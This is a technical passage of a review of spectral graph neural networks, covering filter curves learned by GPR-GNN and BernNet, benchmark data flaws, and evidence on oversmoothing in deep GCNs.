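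Jiang and colleagues suggest that the accidental mixture of coefficients improved HoloNet's accuracy. Their evidence is that Dir-GNN's accuracy ranged from about 19% to 79% on the two graphs as they varied its coefficients. After they rescaled each node's features to length 1, it ranged only from 78.9% to 79.9%. HoloNet's extra matrices add up to a single matrix, so they can't enlarge the set of functions the layer can compute. With plain gradient descent, they would only speed up learning of that combined matrix, by at most a third.

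The audit reports no accuracy for a corrected version of either network, so it supports its claim that performance becomes weak only by argument. For MagNet, it argues that the corrected network would resemble ChebNet. Neither original team seems to have published a reply, and the dispute has had little visible effect on later work. *TwinS-GCN* (2026), which appeared about six months after the audit, still describes HoloNet as a spectral filter that outperforms MagNet.

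### Equal accuracy with different computations

Most of these arguments start from two networks with similar accuracy, which is weaker evidence than it looks because the networks may make different mistakes. Of Cora's 1,000 test papers, SGC classified 810 correctly and GCN about 814. They could disagree on as few as 4 papers, or on as many as 376 if they never misclassified the same one. If their mistakes were unrelated, exactly one of them would be right on about 305 papers. Wu and colleagues report only accuracies, which don't show how often the two networks disagreed.

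Disagreements between SGC and a GCN would be easy to count, but the count needs a baseline, because two GCNs that start from different random weights also disagree on some papers. If SGC disagrees with a GCN no more often than a second GCN does, the filter is a good stand-in for the GCN's predictions. Shared wrong answers would be especially strong evidence, since two networks can agree on easy papers for many different reasons.

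A stricter experiment would train SGC to reproduce the outputs of a particular trained GCN instead of the correct labels. SGC's errors in predicting those outputs on unseen nodes would measure how much of the GCN's computation its filter fails to capture. One could then repeat the experiment with learned filters, such as JacobiConv's, to find out whether SGC falls short because it lacks the GCN's nonlinearity or because its fixed frequency response is a poor choice.

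On Telegram, two very different computations reached similar accuracy. The perceptron that received only link counts and passed no messages scored 89.4%, and MagNet, which filters complex-valued signals, scored 87.6%. In the Austen experiment, the difference between computations is visible in the frequencies. The ReLU network and the learned node-wise filter had the same error, but they turned the same high-frequency input into clearly different outputs.

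## Filters read off networks trained on real graphs

GPR-GNN, BernNet and ChebNetII (He, Wei and Wen, 2022) store their filters as a few trained coefficients, so a researcher can calculate the frequency response exactly without running the network. The resulting curve correctly describes the filter, which is one component of the network. It is much less clear whether the curve shows what filter a graph's labels require, or how the whole network computes its predictions.

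### From coefficients to a curve

In GPR-GNN, the trained coefficients γ_0 to γ_K multiply powers of S, GCN's aggregation operator. Each power of S multiplies the component at frequency λ̃ by another factor of 1 − λ̃, so the curve is

g(λ̃) = γ_0 + γ_1(1 − λ̃) + … + γ_K(1 − λ̃)^K

For example, the coefficients 1, −0.5 and 0.25 give gains of 0.75 at frequency 0, 1 at frequency 1 and 1.31 at frequency 1.5, about the highest frequency of Cora with self-loops. The coefficients alternate in sign, but the filter is a gentle high-pass whose gain rises smoothly with frequency.

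BernNet's curve is a sum of overlapping bumps:

g(λ) = Σ θ_k C(K, k) (1 − λ/2)^(K−k) (λ/2)^k

Here θ_k is a learned height and C(K, k) is the binomial coefficient. BernNet takes its frequencies from L, which is built without self-loops, so its curves have a slightly different horizontal axis from GPR-GNN curves for the same graph.

Unlike BernNet, ChebNetII learns the filter's actual gains at K + 1 fixed frequencies, and it computes the polynomial that passes through those points. For degree 10, the two lowest frequencies are about 0.01 and 0.09, while neighboring frequencies near the middle of the spectrum are 0.28 apart. ChebNetII can therefore represent finer detail near frequencies 0 and 2 than near 1.

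In their tests on real graphs, Chien and colleagues and He and colleagues both put a two-layer perceptron with 64 hidden units before a filter of degree 10. On Cora, the perceptron has about 92,000 weights and the filter has 11. The perceptron turns each paper's 1,433 word features into seven scores, one per class, then the filter processes the scores and a softmax converts them into probabilities. A low-pass curve here means the network predicts each paper's class from its words and then averages the predictions along citations. The network may still use high-frequency patterns in the words, because the perceptron may already have turned them into low-frequency scores.

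### Misreading a plot of coefficients

Chien and colleagues published plots of GPR-GNN's coefficients but not of its filter curves. To interpret the coefficients, they proved that if none is negative and at least one beyond γ_0 is positive, the gain is higher at frequency 0 than at any other frequency, which they call a low-pass filter. They also proved that the coefficients 1, −α, α² and so on, with α between 0 and 1, give a high-pass filter if the polynomial has enough terms.

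Most coefficient sequences fit neither pattern. The coefficients 1, 1 and −0.1 include a negative number, but the filter is low-pass, with gains of 1.9, 1 and 0.48 at frequencies 0, 1 and 1.5. The coefficients 0, 0, 4, 0 and −4 look jagged, like a high-pass sequence, but the gain has two peaks of 1, at frequencies 0.29 and 1.71, and is zero at 0, 1 and 2. He and colleagues similarly objected that the theory behind GPR-GNN covers only a small subset of the coefficients it can learn.

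### The published shapes

Chien and colleagues trained GPR-GNN on five homophilic and five heterophilic graphs. Every learned coefficient was positive on the homophilic graphs, and at least one was negative on each heterophilic graph. On Cora, much of the coefficient weight was on the later steps. If all of it were on step 10, the gain would fall to 0.35 at frequency 0.1, making the filter a very narrow low-pass one. On Texas, the coefficients alternated in sign and shrank, as in the high-pass theorem. They also zigzagged on Squirrel. On Actor, a graph of actors linked by co-occurrence, the largest coefficient was γ_0, which multiplies each node's own scores.

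He and colleagues used the same ten graphs and plotted some of BernNet's learned filters. The filter for Actor was almost flat, which agrees well with GPR-GNN's large γ_0, since a flat curve leaves each node's scores as they are. Two polynomial families with different constraints therefore led to the same interpretation of Actor. On Squirrel and Chameleon, BernNet's curves resembled combs, with several peaks. GPR-GNN's zigzagging coefficients on Squirrel could produce either a comb or a high-pass filter, so checking whether the two networks agree would require converting those coefficients into a curve.

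The level of homophily does not determine the shape of the learned filter. In both Actor and Squirrel, a node shares its label with about 22% of its neighbours on average, but BernNet learned a flat filter for Actor and a comb-shaped one for Squirrel.

The next table gives the percentage of test nodes that four of Chien and colleagues' networks classified correctly. The perceptron ignores edges. The synthetic graph has two classes, and its features carry no information about the classes. Every network trained on 60% of the nodes in each graph.

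| Graph | Homophily | Perceptron | APPNP | SGC | GPR-GNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.83 | 76.4 | 88.1 | 86.6 | 88.7 |
| Chameleon | 0.25 | 46.7 | 51.9 | 63.0 | 67.5 |
| Squirrel | 0.22 | 31.3 | 34.8 | 43.1 | 49.9 |
| Actor | 0.22 | 38.6 | 38.9 | 29.4 | 39.3 |
| Texas | 0.06 | 92.3 | 91.2 | 55.2 | 92.9 |
| Synthetic | 0.04 | 49.8 | 48.9 | 79.0 | 98.8 |

Chien and colleagues set Texas beside Cora at the start of their paper to illustrate a heterophilic filter, but it was a poor choice because GPR-GNN beat the perceptron there by only 0.7 points. Each test set has about 37 nodes, so the difference is a quarter of a node per split. A curve can describe the filter in such a network perfectly and still explain almost none of the network's accuracy. Squirrel and Chameleon are much better places to look for a useful filter, since GPR-GNN leads the perceptron by about 19 points on Squirrel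 and 21 on Chameleon.

### Would another run give the same curve?

Chien and colleagues ran each experiment 100 times with different splits and starting weights, and drew 95% confidence bands around the coefficients. If the bands describe the average, as is usual, they are about a tenth as wide as the range that holds 95% of individual runs. In that case, a narrow band shows that the average is well measured, but single networks may still differ considerably from it.

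Averaging also misleads if the runs differ in sign, because reversing the sign of every coefficient gives an equivalent filter, as Chien and colleagues note. If half the runs were reversed, the average would be close to zero even if every run had learned the same shape. Plotting all 100 curves after aligning their signs and scales would show whether the runs learned the same shape.

The coefficient plots also come from networks trained with plenty of labels. With 60% of the synthetic graph's nodes labelled, accuracy was 98.8% whether the coefficients started at random values or at ones Chien and colleagues could choose. With 2.5% labelled, it was 88.4% from random values and 97.2% from chosen ones. The starting filter evidently influences the result when labels are few, so a curve from the 60% setting may be a bad guide to a network trained on Cora's usual 140 labelled papers.

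In a harsher experiment, GPR-GNN started with all its weight on step 10. At first, the network gave every node the same label in 84 of 100 runs on Cora and in all 100 on Texas. After training, accuracy was 88.3% on Cora, close to the usual 88.7%, and 52.1% on Squirrel, about two points above the main result. Training can thus recover accuracy from a very poor starting curve, but this does not show that it recovers the usual curve. The gap on Squirrel suggests that training may have settled on different solutions there.

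BernNet's heights cannot be negative, so its gains cannot be either, which further complicates its results. He and colleagues justify this restriction by deriving filters from an optimization problem in which negative gains would be invalid, but a classifier may still benefit from one. On the three-node path, the filter 1 − λ has gains 1, 0 and −1 and turns (1, 0, 0) into (0, 0.71, 0), sending the left node's value to its neighbour. Making the negative gain positive gives |1 − λ|, with gains 1, 0 and 1, which returns (0.5, 0, 0.5), splitting the value between the two ends. If the data favoured a curve that crosses zero, BernNet would have to learn a different one, and extra peaks might be a by-product of that restriction.

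FeTA, which Bastos and others proposed in 2022, learns a different filter for each input graph, so a network that classifies molecules has as many curves as there are molecules. One could plot the average and spread of the curves for each class of molecule, but the average may not describe how the network treats any particular molecule. If the filter's coefficients depend on the atoms' features as well as on the bonds, changing a feature also changes the filter. The curve for the original molecule would then fail to predict the new output, just as a frozen attention matrix does. Small molecules also have few distinct frequencies, so much of each curve lies between those frequencies and doesn't affect the output.

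### Are comb filters necessary?

He and colleagues suggest that comb-like filters may be necessary for Chameleon and Squirrel, because BernNet beat every competitor on those graphs by at least one point. The evidence for this is weak, because GPR-GNN was the closest competitor on both graphs and its margin of error overlapped BernNet's. GPR-GNN also uses polynomials of degree 10, so it can learn a comb-like filter too, and may have done so.

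Wang and Zhang's linear network, JacobiConv, later beat BernNet on both graphs using a separate filter for each class, so good performance doesn't require a single comb shared by all classes. A comb might still be the best filter for BernNet's perceptron, since training adjusts the two together.

A researcher could test this by replacing the comb in a trained BernNet with a smooth curve that has the same average gain, keeping the perceptron fixed, and counting how many predictions change. If the curve is a good guide to what the network computes, a second edit of similar size, at frequencies where the perceptron's scores have little energy, should change few predictions. The researcher could then retrain the perceptron around the smooth curve. If accuracy fell after the first edit but recovered after retraining, the original network relied on its comb but the task did not require one.

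### Matching the filter to the labels

If learned filters work because they suit the labels, it should be possible to predict from a curve which networks will do well. Chen, Ma and Wang (2022), in *When Does A Spectral Graph Neural Network Fail in Node Classification?*, turn this idea into a score called response efficiency:

Σ g(λ_i) a_i² / (Σ g(λ_i) × Σ a_i²)

Here a_i is the label signal's component at frequency λ_i. For two classes, this signal is 1 on the nodes of one class and −1 on the others. The score is high if the filter concentrates its gain at the frequencies where the label signal has most of its energy.

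If the two ends of the three-node path belong to one class and the middle node to the other, the class labels give the signal (1, −1, 1). This signal has energy 0.09 at frequency 0, none at frequency 1 and 2.91 at frequency 2. The low-pass filter 2 − λ scores 0.02, a flat filter scores 0.33 and the high-pass filter λ scores 0.65. This ranking makes sense for a heterophilic graph.

Chen and colleagues also connect label frequencies with homophily. The energy-weighted average frequency of a class's label signal is 1 − p₁, and its variance is p₂ − p₁². Here p₁ and p₂ are roughly the chances that a random walk starting in the class is in it after one step and after two steps. Estimating these chances therefore gives an estimate of the centre and spread of the label frequencies without computing eigenvectors.

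Two graphs with the same homophily can spread a label's energy differently across frequencies, and the two-step number, p₂, reflects the difference. Chien and colleagues give an example with four classes of node, coloured blue, green, orange and purple. Suppose the classes are equally large and every blue or green node links to every orange or purple node. No node has a neighbour of its own class, so p₁ is 0. Two steps from a blue node are equally likely to end at a blue or a green node, so p₂ is 1/2. A quarter of the blue label's energy is at frequency 0, half is at 1 and a quarter is at 2. If blue nodes instead link only to orange ones and green nodes only to purple ones, homophily is still zero, but two steps always lead back to the same colour. Then p₂ is 1, and the energy is split equally between frequencies 0 and 2.

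For the second arrangement, a high-pass filter would remove half of the label's energy. A filter such as (1 − λ)², which is SGC's filter without self-loops, is better because it keeps both ends of the spectrum and removes the middle. So heterophily alone is no reason to expect a high-pass curve.

In the accuracy table, SGC classified 79.0% of the synthetic graph's nodes correctly, while APPNP and the perceptron did no better than guessing. This result is at odds with Chien and colleagues' argument that APPNP and SGC both suppress high frequencies and are therefore inadequate for heterophilic graphs. With self-loops included, the labels lie near frequency 1.6. SGC's two aggregation steps give this frequency a gain of (−0.6)², or 0.36, and remove frequency 1 altogether. APPNP with α = 0.1 has gains of 0.065 at frequency 1.6 and 0.10 at frequency 1, so it weakens the labels relative to the middle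 of the spectrum. The curves predict the difference between the two networks well, but calling both filters "low-pass" hides it.

The ranking reverses on Actor and Texas. The perceptron does well there without the graph, so the best filter leaves its scores unchanged. APPNP can nearly do this. With α = 0.9, one of the settings that Chien and colleagues tried, its gain stays above 0.85 from frequency 0 to 1.5. SGC cannot, because its filter is fixed and removes frequency 1. Predicting accuracy therefore requires the frequencies of the perceptron's errors as well as those of the labels, because a filter that matches the labels adds little if the perceptron's scores are already right.

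### What the match can predict

Chen and colleagues derive a lower bound on prediction error to support their score. For two classes and n nodes, the squared error of the predicted probabilities for one class exceeds

0.209n − ¼ Σ ψ(y_i z_i)

where y_i is 1 or −1 depending on the node's class, z_i is the filtered difference between the two class scores, and ψ cuts off values below −1 or above 1. Random guessing gives an error of 0.25n. When the filter's output has no relation to the labels and the sum is zero, the bound is close to that. When the output fits the labels well the bound drops below zero, so it can show that a filter will fail but never that it will succeed.

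They then rewrite the sum over nodes as a sum over frequencies, with ψ applied to each frequency's contribution, and call this step trivial. The step is wrong, because cutting off values node by node is different from cutting them off frequency by frequency. For example, in a ring of six nodes with alternating classes, the labels lie entirely at frequency 2. If the gain there is 1 and the score difference is 5 for one class and −5 for the other, the network is right and nearly certain at every node, with a total error of about 0.0003. Under the rewritten bound, the error would have to be above 1. The node-by-node bound still holds, but it does not by itself establish that response efficiency controls error.

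The score can also favor a filter that leaves the network able to predict only the majority class. Suppose every node has the same degree and 90% of the nodes are in one class. The label signal then has 64% of its energy at frequency 0, and the highest-scoring filter keeps almost only that frequency, so its output is the same at every node. Another difficulty is that the perceptron can compensate for a small gain by enlarging its scores, unless the gain is zero.

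Testing the idea across published networks is difficult because they differ in much more than their filters. *A Comprehensive Benchmark on Spectral GNNs* (Liao, Liu and Zhu, 2025) addresses this by implementing more than 30 networks, sorted into 27 types of filter, in one framework. This makes it possible to test whether the match between curve and labels predicts accuracy on graphs not used to choose the filter. A fair comparison would also include a simpler predictor, such as the perceptron's accuracy. The benchmark has since had a corrigendum, so its results should come from the corrected version.

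Even a well-matched curve does not show which nodes the network classifies correctly. Suppose there are two classes and each neighbour independently shares a node's class with probability 0.8. A majority vote of the neighbours is right 80% of the time for a node with one neighbour and 94% of the time for a node with five. The filter is the same for both nodes, so a single accuracy figure for a curve can hide large differences in accuracy between nodes of different degree.

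### Duplicate nodes in Chameleon and Squirrel

Much of the evidence for unusual curves comes from Chameleon and Squirrel. Platonov and others reported in 2023 that both graphs contain many duplicates, which are nodes with the same neighbours and the same label. Removing them reduced Squirrel from 5,201 nodes to 2,223 and Chameleon from 2,277 to 890. The duplicates are a serious flaw because a network can label a test node correctly by recognising its copy from the training set. With 60% of the nodes in the training set, a test node with one duplicate has a 60% chance of having a copy there, and a test node with two has an 84% chance of having at least one.

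The duplicates could also affect the shape of the learned curve. Two unlinked nodes i and j with exactly the same neighbours differ only at frequency 1, like the papers that share a single neighbour. For any filter, the difference between their outputs is therefore

y_i − y_j = g(1)(x_i − x_j)

where x is the filter's input. If the gain at frequency 1 is zero, the two nodes always get the same output, however different their features are. Since duplicates have the same label, training would reward a dip at frequency 1. The comb filter in BernNet's planted-frequency test, |sin(πλ)|, has exactly such a dip. Some part of the comb-like shape on the real graphs could thus be a way of copying labels between duplicates rather than a sign of how Wikipedia pages relate to their neighbours.

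Retraining BernNet on the graphs without duplicates would test this explanation. If the dip became shallower while the rest of the curve stayed the same, the duplicates probably caused the dip. The old accuracy figures would also need to be measured again without the duplicates, because Platonov and others found that removing them lowered many networks' scores and changed their ranking.

The small web graphs are no better. Platonov and others point out that one of Texas's five classes has a single member, so no split can put that class in both the training and the test set. They also assembled five new heterophilic graphs, on which standard message-passing networks usually beat networks designed for heterophily, including GPR-GNN and JacobiConv. The better networks' success on those graphs evidently did not depend mainly on a flexible filter curve.

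## Deep networks: predicted smoothing against measured behaviour

The filter description gives its most precise prediction for deep networks. If every layer aggregates with the same filter, K layers raise each gain to the power K. A GCN layer on the three-node path has gains of 1, 1/2 and −1/6, so ten layers together have gains of 1, about 0.001 and almost 0. Only the component along the frequency-0 eigenvector remains, and that eigenvector's entries depend only on the nodes' degrees.

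The signals (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1) start at opposite ends of the path. After ten rounds of aggregation alone, both are (0.29, 0.35, 0.29) to two decimal places, and they differ by only 0.001 at each end. *Deeper Insights into Graph Convolutional Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning* (Li, Han and Wu, 2018) named this problem oversmoothing and proved that repeated aggregation with GCN's operator always makes signals converge in this way on a connected graph.

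The proof covers aggregation alone, without weights or ReLU. As an illustration, the paper applies GCNs of one to five layers to a social network of 34 karate club members in two classes. The classes were fairly well separated after two layers and mixed after three. But these GCNs had random weights, so the example shows only what happens before training. In trained networks on Cora, adding a second layer raised accuracy from 70.8% to 79.8%, so some smoothing helps.

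### Dirichlet energy

The usual measure of collapse is Dirichlet energy, which is the variation xᵀLx added up over all channels. The version that suits a GCN includes the self-loops in the degrees:

E(H) = Σ over edges (i, j) of ‖h_i/√(d_i + 1) − h_j/√(d_j + 1)‖²

Here h_i is the list of features at node i. The component at frequency 0 contributes nothing to this sum. The signal (1, 0, 0) on the path has an energy of 0.5, which ten rounds of aggregation reduce to about 0.0000002.

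Energy also falls when a network merely shrinks its features. Halving every value divides the energy by four but leaves the proportions among the frequencies unchanged. Dividing the energy by the squared length of the features removes this effect.

Many papers leave out the degrees and sum ‖h_i − h_j‖² instead. This sum is zero only if all nodes have identical features, which deep stacks of averaging layers, such as GAT's, tend to produce. A GCN can collapse completely while the sum stays above zero. For example, in a star with eight outer nodes, the surviving eigenvector has entries proportional to 3 at the centre and 1.41 at each outer node. Its energy is 0.8 times its squared length, although it contains only degree information.

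### The theorem of Oono and Suzuki

Oono and Suzuki (2019), in *Graph Neural Networks Exponentially Lose Expressive Power for Node Classification*, extended the result to networks with weights and ReLU. Let d(H) be the distance from the features H to the nearest fully collapsed features, in which every channel is a multiple of the frequency-0 eigenvector. After K layers,

d(H_K) ≤ (sμ)^K d(H_0)

where s is the largest factor by which any weight matrix can stretch a vector, and μ is the size of the largest gain above frequency 0. If sμ is less than 1, the features approach collapse exponentially fast.

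Aggregation multiplies the distance by at most μ, and the weights multiply it by at most s. The remaining step is to show that ReLU cannot increase it. Split a signal x into its positive and negative parts, so that x = x⁺ − x⁻, and let e be the frequency-0 eigenvector with length 1. The squared distance from x to the nearest multiple of e is |x|² − (e·x)². ReLU replaces x with x⁺, which lowers the squared distance by

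|x⁻|² − (e·x⁻)² + 2(e·x⁺)(e·x⁻)

The first two terms together cannot be negative because e has length 1, and the last term cannot be negative because every entry of e is positive.

On the path, μ is 1/2, so the theorem guarantees collapse whenever s is below 2. On Cora, it does so only when s is below about 1.0036. If s is below 1, the features shrink to zero on any graph, so the theorem gives a nontrivial result for Cora only when s is between 1 and about 1.0036. Cong, Ramezani and Mahdavi (2021), in *On Provable Benefits of Depth in Training Graph Convolutional Networks*, point out that ordinary random weights already fall outside this range. For large square weight matrices, s is about 2 before training and usually grows during training.

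Above the threshold, collapse may or may not happen. Suppose the two channels on the path are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The weights subtract the second channel from the first and double the result, giving (2, 0, −2), and make the other new channel its negative, (−2, 0, 2). For these weights s is 4, so sμ is 2. Aggregation halves both new channels, and ReLU then returns the original features. A plain GCN with these weights in every layer therefore keeps the two ends of the path apart at any depth, although the gains of its aggregation operator predict collapse after ten layers.

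Oono and Suzuki tested whether training produces weights above the threshold. Because Cora's threshold is close to 1, they added random edges to the graph, which raised it to 1.11. In three-layer networks, s stayed above the threshold throughout training. Networks with s held below the threshold were less accurate in almost every configuration. Accuracy also correlated with how much of the output lay outside the collapsed part (0.83 excluding one-layer networks), but larger weights were associated with higher accuracy too, so the correlation doesn't establish the cause.

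### Collapse before training

Untrained networks behave much as the filter description predicts. In *Stability-Shaped Deep Graph Learning* (2026), energy fell rapidly in randomly initialised 100-layer GCN and GAT stacks on a 10 × 10 grid. *Beyond the Laplacian* (2026) applied GCN's operator repeatedly to random noise on four kinds of synthetic graph with 1,000 nodes each, and the energy fell to a low plateau instead of zero. The plateau probably comes from the energy formula, since a fully collapsed GCN signal still has some energy if the formula doesn't match the operator's degrees.

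Park, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *The Oversmoothing Fallacy*, argue that researchers have wrongly blamed aggregation for oversmoothing. They took untrained 128-layer networks and removed aggregation, the weights or ReLU in different combinations. On Cora and Chameleon, energy fell exponentially whenever ReLU was present, even without aggregation. It fell much more slowly with aggregation alone. In the full networks, nearly all features were close to zero after the first few layers.

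The standard Glorot initialization causes this shrinkage. It sets the size of the random weights so that a linear layer preserves the average squared feature, but ReLU then removes about half of that average at every layer. By comparison, one aggregation step on Cora removes only about 0.7% of the energy in the slowest-decaying component. He initialization doubles the variance of the weights to compensate for ReLU, and energy fell much more slowly when Park and colleagues used it.

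Their measurements don't support the conclusion that aggregation has only a marginal effect. All three measures shrink when the features shrink, so they mix a loss of scale with a change in the proportions of different frequencies. ReLU may cause most of the loss of scale, while aggregation causes most of the change in proportions.

In *Oversmoothing, "Oversquashing", Heterophily, Long-Range, and more*, Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Errica (2025) found that the energy of a GCN on Cora collapsed with depth, but exploded when they doubled every weight matrix. Without biases, doubling the weights only scales the output by 2 per layer, so the predicted classes stay the same. Energy divided by squared length was nearly flat in both cases. They take this as a sign that the GCN was rescaling its features, not necessarily oversmoothing them. But they use the energy formula without degrees, and this ratio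 would then also be flat for a fully collapsed GCN.

### What changes after training

Cong and colleagues compared GCNs on Cora before training and after 500 weight updates. The distance from collapse fell with depth in the untrained networks but rose in the trained ones. Because larger weights could explain some of that rise, the researchers ran a separate test in which they normalized the features before measuring the distances between nodes. These distances shrank with depth under aggregation alone. With weights and ReLU, they grew again beyond a certain depth, and a change of scale cannot explain that growth.

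*Don't be Afraid of Over-Smoothing And Over-Squashing* (Kormann, Doerr and Lutzeyer, 2026) reports the most systematic recent measurements. They tuned and trained networks of 2 to 64 layers on seven datasets and measured the final features. The energy of the trained GCNs' features did not fall exponentially with depth. The angles between the features of nearby nodes did shrink somewhat, so the features apparently grew longer while pointing in more similar directions. On the Photo graph and on Roman-Empire, a heterophilic graph of words, accuracy fell before the angles did.

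*Demystifying Oversmoothing in Sheaf Neural Networks* (2026) also found a mismatch on Cora, where the GCN's accuracy dropped sharply beyond eight layers although its energy hardly fell. The paper attributes the steady energy to biases, the learned constants that many networks add at each layer. A bias adds the same values to every node, and aggregation turns these into a pattern that depends only on the graph. This pattern can keep the energy high while the network loses the original features' information about each node. High energy therefore does not prove that a network has avoided oversmoothing.

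### Accuracy from 2 to 64 layers

Kormann, Doerr and Lutzeyer compared GCN with several designs meant to prevent oversmoothing. PairNorm rescales the features after each layer to keep the total distance between nodes stable. GCNII, which Chen and others introduced in 2020, mixes the initial features H_0 back in at every layer:

H′ = σ(((1 − α)SH + αH_0)((1 − β)I + βW))

The number α sets the share of the initial features, and β limits how far the weights can depart from leaving the channels unchanged.

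| Dataset | Network | 2 layers | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | GCN | 77.1 | 74.3 | 36.0 | 31.9 | 31.9 | 31.9 |
| Cora | GCN with PairNorm | 69.6 | 63.9 | 60.4 | 43.0 | 36.4 | 38.5 |
| Cora | GCNII | 76.3 | 75.3 | 75.7 | 75.6 | 67.3 | 76.3 |
| Pubmed | GCN | 87.7 | 86.1 | 83.0 | 79.3 | 63.2 | 40.5 |
| Pubmed | GCN with PairNorm | 87.9 | 86.4 | 85.8 | 84.7 | 84.7 | 80.2 |
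| Pubmed | GCNII | 88.3 | 88.2 | 88.4 | 88.5 | 88.2 | 88.6 |
| Roman-Empire | GCN | 41.5 | 27.3 | 18.7 | 16.5 | 15.0 | 14.6 |
| Roman-Empire | GCNII | 56.9 | 65.1 | 61.0 | 60.3 | 59.0 | 58.0 |

The filter description predicts GCNII's stability well. Without ReLU and with β = 0, each layer multiplies a component's current gain by (1 − α) times the gain of S, then adds α. On the path with α = 0.1, the gains settle at 1, 0.18 and 0.09 instead of approaching 1, 0 and 0. APPNP has the same response. A filter curve that includes the connection to the initial features predicts no collapse at any depth.

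An ordinary residual connection gives less protection, slowing the collapse without preventing it. With W = I, it changes the path's gains to 2, 1.5 and 0.83, so after ten layers the middle component still has 6% of its original strength relative to the lowest, compared with 0.1% without the connection. Oono and Suzuki expected for a similar reason that residual connections might not help, but they noted that others had already used them to train a 56-layer network successfully.

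PairNorm is designed to keep node representations apart, but its accuracy on Cora still fell to 38.5% at 64 layers, which is hard to explain by distance alone. The distances it preserves may have little to do with the classes. GCNII beat GCN by 15 points on Roman-Empire with only two layers, so some of its advantage comes from keeping each node's own features available rather than from allowing more layers.

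Kormann, Doerr and Lutzeyer argue that depth often hurts because distant nodes contain little useful information. GCNII's results are compatible with this, since greater depth rarely improved its accuracy by much. But a lack of useful information cannot fully explain GCN's results on Cora. Every run with 16 or more layers scored exactly 31.9%, almost certainly by giving all the test papers the most common label. A network that had merely collected irrelevant information would still give different papers different labels.

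### Lost information or failed training

Cong and colleagues trained deep GCNs on Cora without dropout, which randomly hides features, or weight decay, which penalizes large weights. They found that these networks could fit the training labels almost perfectly, but the deeper ones needed more training and did worse on unseen papers. Kormann, Doerr and Lutzeyer always used dropout on Cora and stopped training after 30 passes without improvement, so training may have ended before some of their deep GCNs had learned much.

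If a network fits the training labels, usable differences between the training nodes have survived all the layers. Smoothing may still do harm, because the network may have to amplify tiny differences to tell nodes apart, which also amplifies noise. Cong and colleagues' theory links the gap between training and test performance to the number of layers, the number of training steps and the largest stretch factor of the weights. Large weights can therefore counteract smoothing while making the network generalize worse.

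Park and colleagues blame vanishing gradients, a common problem in all deep networks. When features shrink towards zero, so do the gradients used to update each layer. They added residual (skip) connections and batch normalization, which rescales each channel to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With both, GCNs kept stable accuracy at up to 1,024 layers, although accuracy on many datasets was still highest with few layers.

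The success of this remedy doesn't rule out aggregation as a cause, because batch normalization also counteracts smoothing. On a graph where every node has the same degree, the frequency-0 eigenvector is constant, so subtracting the mean removes exactly the component that would otherwise dominate. Dividing by the standard deviation then restores the magnitude of the others.

Park and colleagues also trained GCNs on five datasets after giving every node the same features. These networks reached at least 91.3% of their usual accuracy, which the paper presents as recovery from oversmoothing. But identical features are a GCN's collapsed state only if all nodes have the same degree. On a three-node path, the features (1, 1, 1) still have about 1% of their energy outside frequency 0, and a network can amplify that part. With features proportional to √(degree + 1), a GCN without biases or normalization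 would start in the collapsed state and, by Oono and Suzuki's theorem, could never leave it, whatever its weights.

*Backward Oversmoothing* (Keriven, 2025) describes a failure of training that is specific to graph networks. Training sends the errors at the output back through the layers, and each layer's aggregation smooths them on the way. Suppose the three nodes of the path have target values 1, 0 and −1, and their features have become identical. The last layer must then predict the same number for all three, and the best choice is 0. The errors are −1, 0 and 1. Their average is zero, so once smoothing has averaged them, the earlier layers receive almost no signal to change, and the network gets stuck with a large error.

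Keriven proves that this happens in sufficiently deep networks if the features oversmooth and the weights are not too large. He also constructs ordinary networks without aggregation in which the last layer has finished learning but an earlier layer still has a large gradient. A 100-layer network on WikiCS, a graph of Wikipedia articles, showed the predicted smoothing in both directions. But the theorem can require enormous depth. With Cora's value of μ, and ignoring the constants in the bound, reducing the gradients to 0.01 would take about 2,500 layers even with favourable weights. The proof describes a real mechanism, but it cannot explain why GCNs fail on Cora at 8 or 16 layers.

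Training deep GCNs with He initialization but no skip connections or normalization would help separate the two explanations. These networks should train much better if shrinking features are the main problem, but should still get stuck if smoothed errors are.

### Where a signal goes

Dirichlet energy also does not measure where on the graph a signal is. On the path, (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1) have the same energy but lie at opposite ends. Nagar and colleagues measure location with observables, an idea from quantum mechanics. They give each node a coordinate and weight it by the squared value of a unit-length signal at that node, which yields a mean location and a variance. Their routing measure is the average squared distance of the final signal from a target location, divided by the variance of the initial signal. A low value means that the signal has reached the target and stayed concentrated.

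In the simplest test, the network had to move a noisy bump by a fixed angle around a ring of nodes. GCN, GAT and a real-valued version of the paper's own network had test losses between 0.61 and 0.93. The full network, which uses complex numbers to give a signal a direction of travel, had a loss of 0.0003. A polynomial filter on the ring treats clockwise and anticlockwise alike, so GCN's filter predicts this failure even if no energy is lost.

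Nagar and colleagues also examined networks trained to label regions of photographs. They cut the signal into pieces by location, passed each piece through one trained layer and measured how far its mean location moved. Their network moved the pieces substantially at every layer. It scored 0.35 on this task, compared with 0.29 for a network with unitary layers and 0.13 for GCN (higher is better). Unitary aggregation preserves a signal's total energy, so it avoids the shrinkage that GCN's gains cause. The scores suggest that preventing shrinkage helps and that directing the signal helps further, though the networks also differ in other ways.

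### How far the prediction holds

For a linear stack without residual connections, the powers of the gains correctly give the relative strength of every frequency within each channel that the weights only rescale, but they do not imply that accuracy must collapse after a few layers. Park and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which repeated aggregation without weights between the steps caused no significant loss of accuracy. Cora's spectrum helps explain why, because its slowest component above frequency 0 keeps about 70% of its strength after 100 aggregation steps, and on a homophilic graph the low frequencies carry much of the information about the classes.

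Once training adjusts the other parts of the network, the powers of GCN's gains no longer predict what the whole network does. Weights can cancel the signal component that aggregation favours, ReLU can create new frequencies, and biases can maintain energy unrelated to the input. The filter curve alone cannot explain why plain GCNs fail at 16 layers, because the same aggregation operator works at far greater depth with skip connections and normalization. A direct test would measure each frequency's share of the signal at every layer of one deep network, before and after training.

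## Networks built so that the filter is the explanation

A designer can start with a problem whose meaning is clear and build a layer that solves it, instead of extracting a filter from a trained network. The layer's parameters then have a definite meaning before training, and training only sets their values.

### A smoothing problem with a known solution

Suppose a signal x contains noise, and the layer should return a signal z that stays close to x but varies less across edges. Tikhonov regularization, a standard way to make this trade-off, chooses the z that minimizes

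q‖x − z‖² + zᵀLz

The first term is the squared distance from the input, and the second is the variation of z across edges. The positive number q sets how much the input counts. At the minimum the derivative is zero, so q(z − x) + Lz = 0, which gives

z = (L + qI)^(-1) q x

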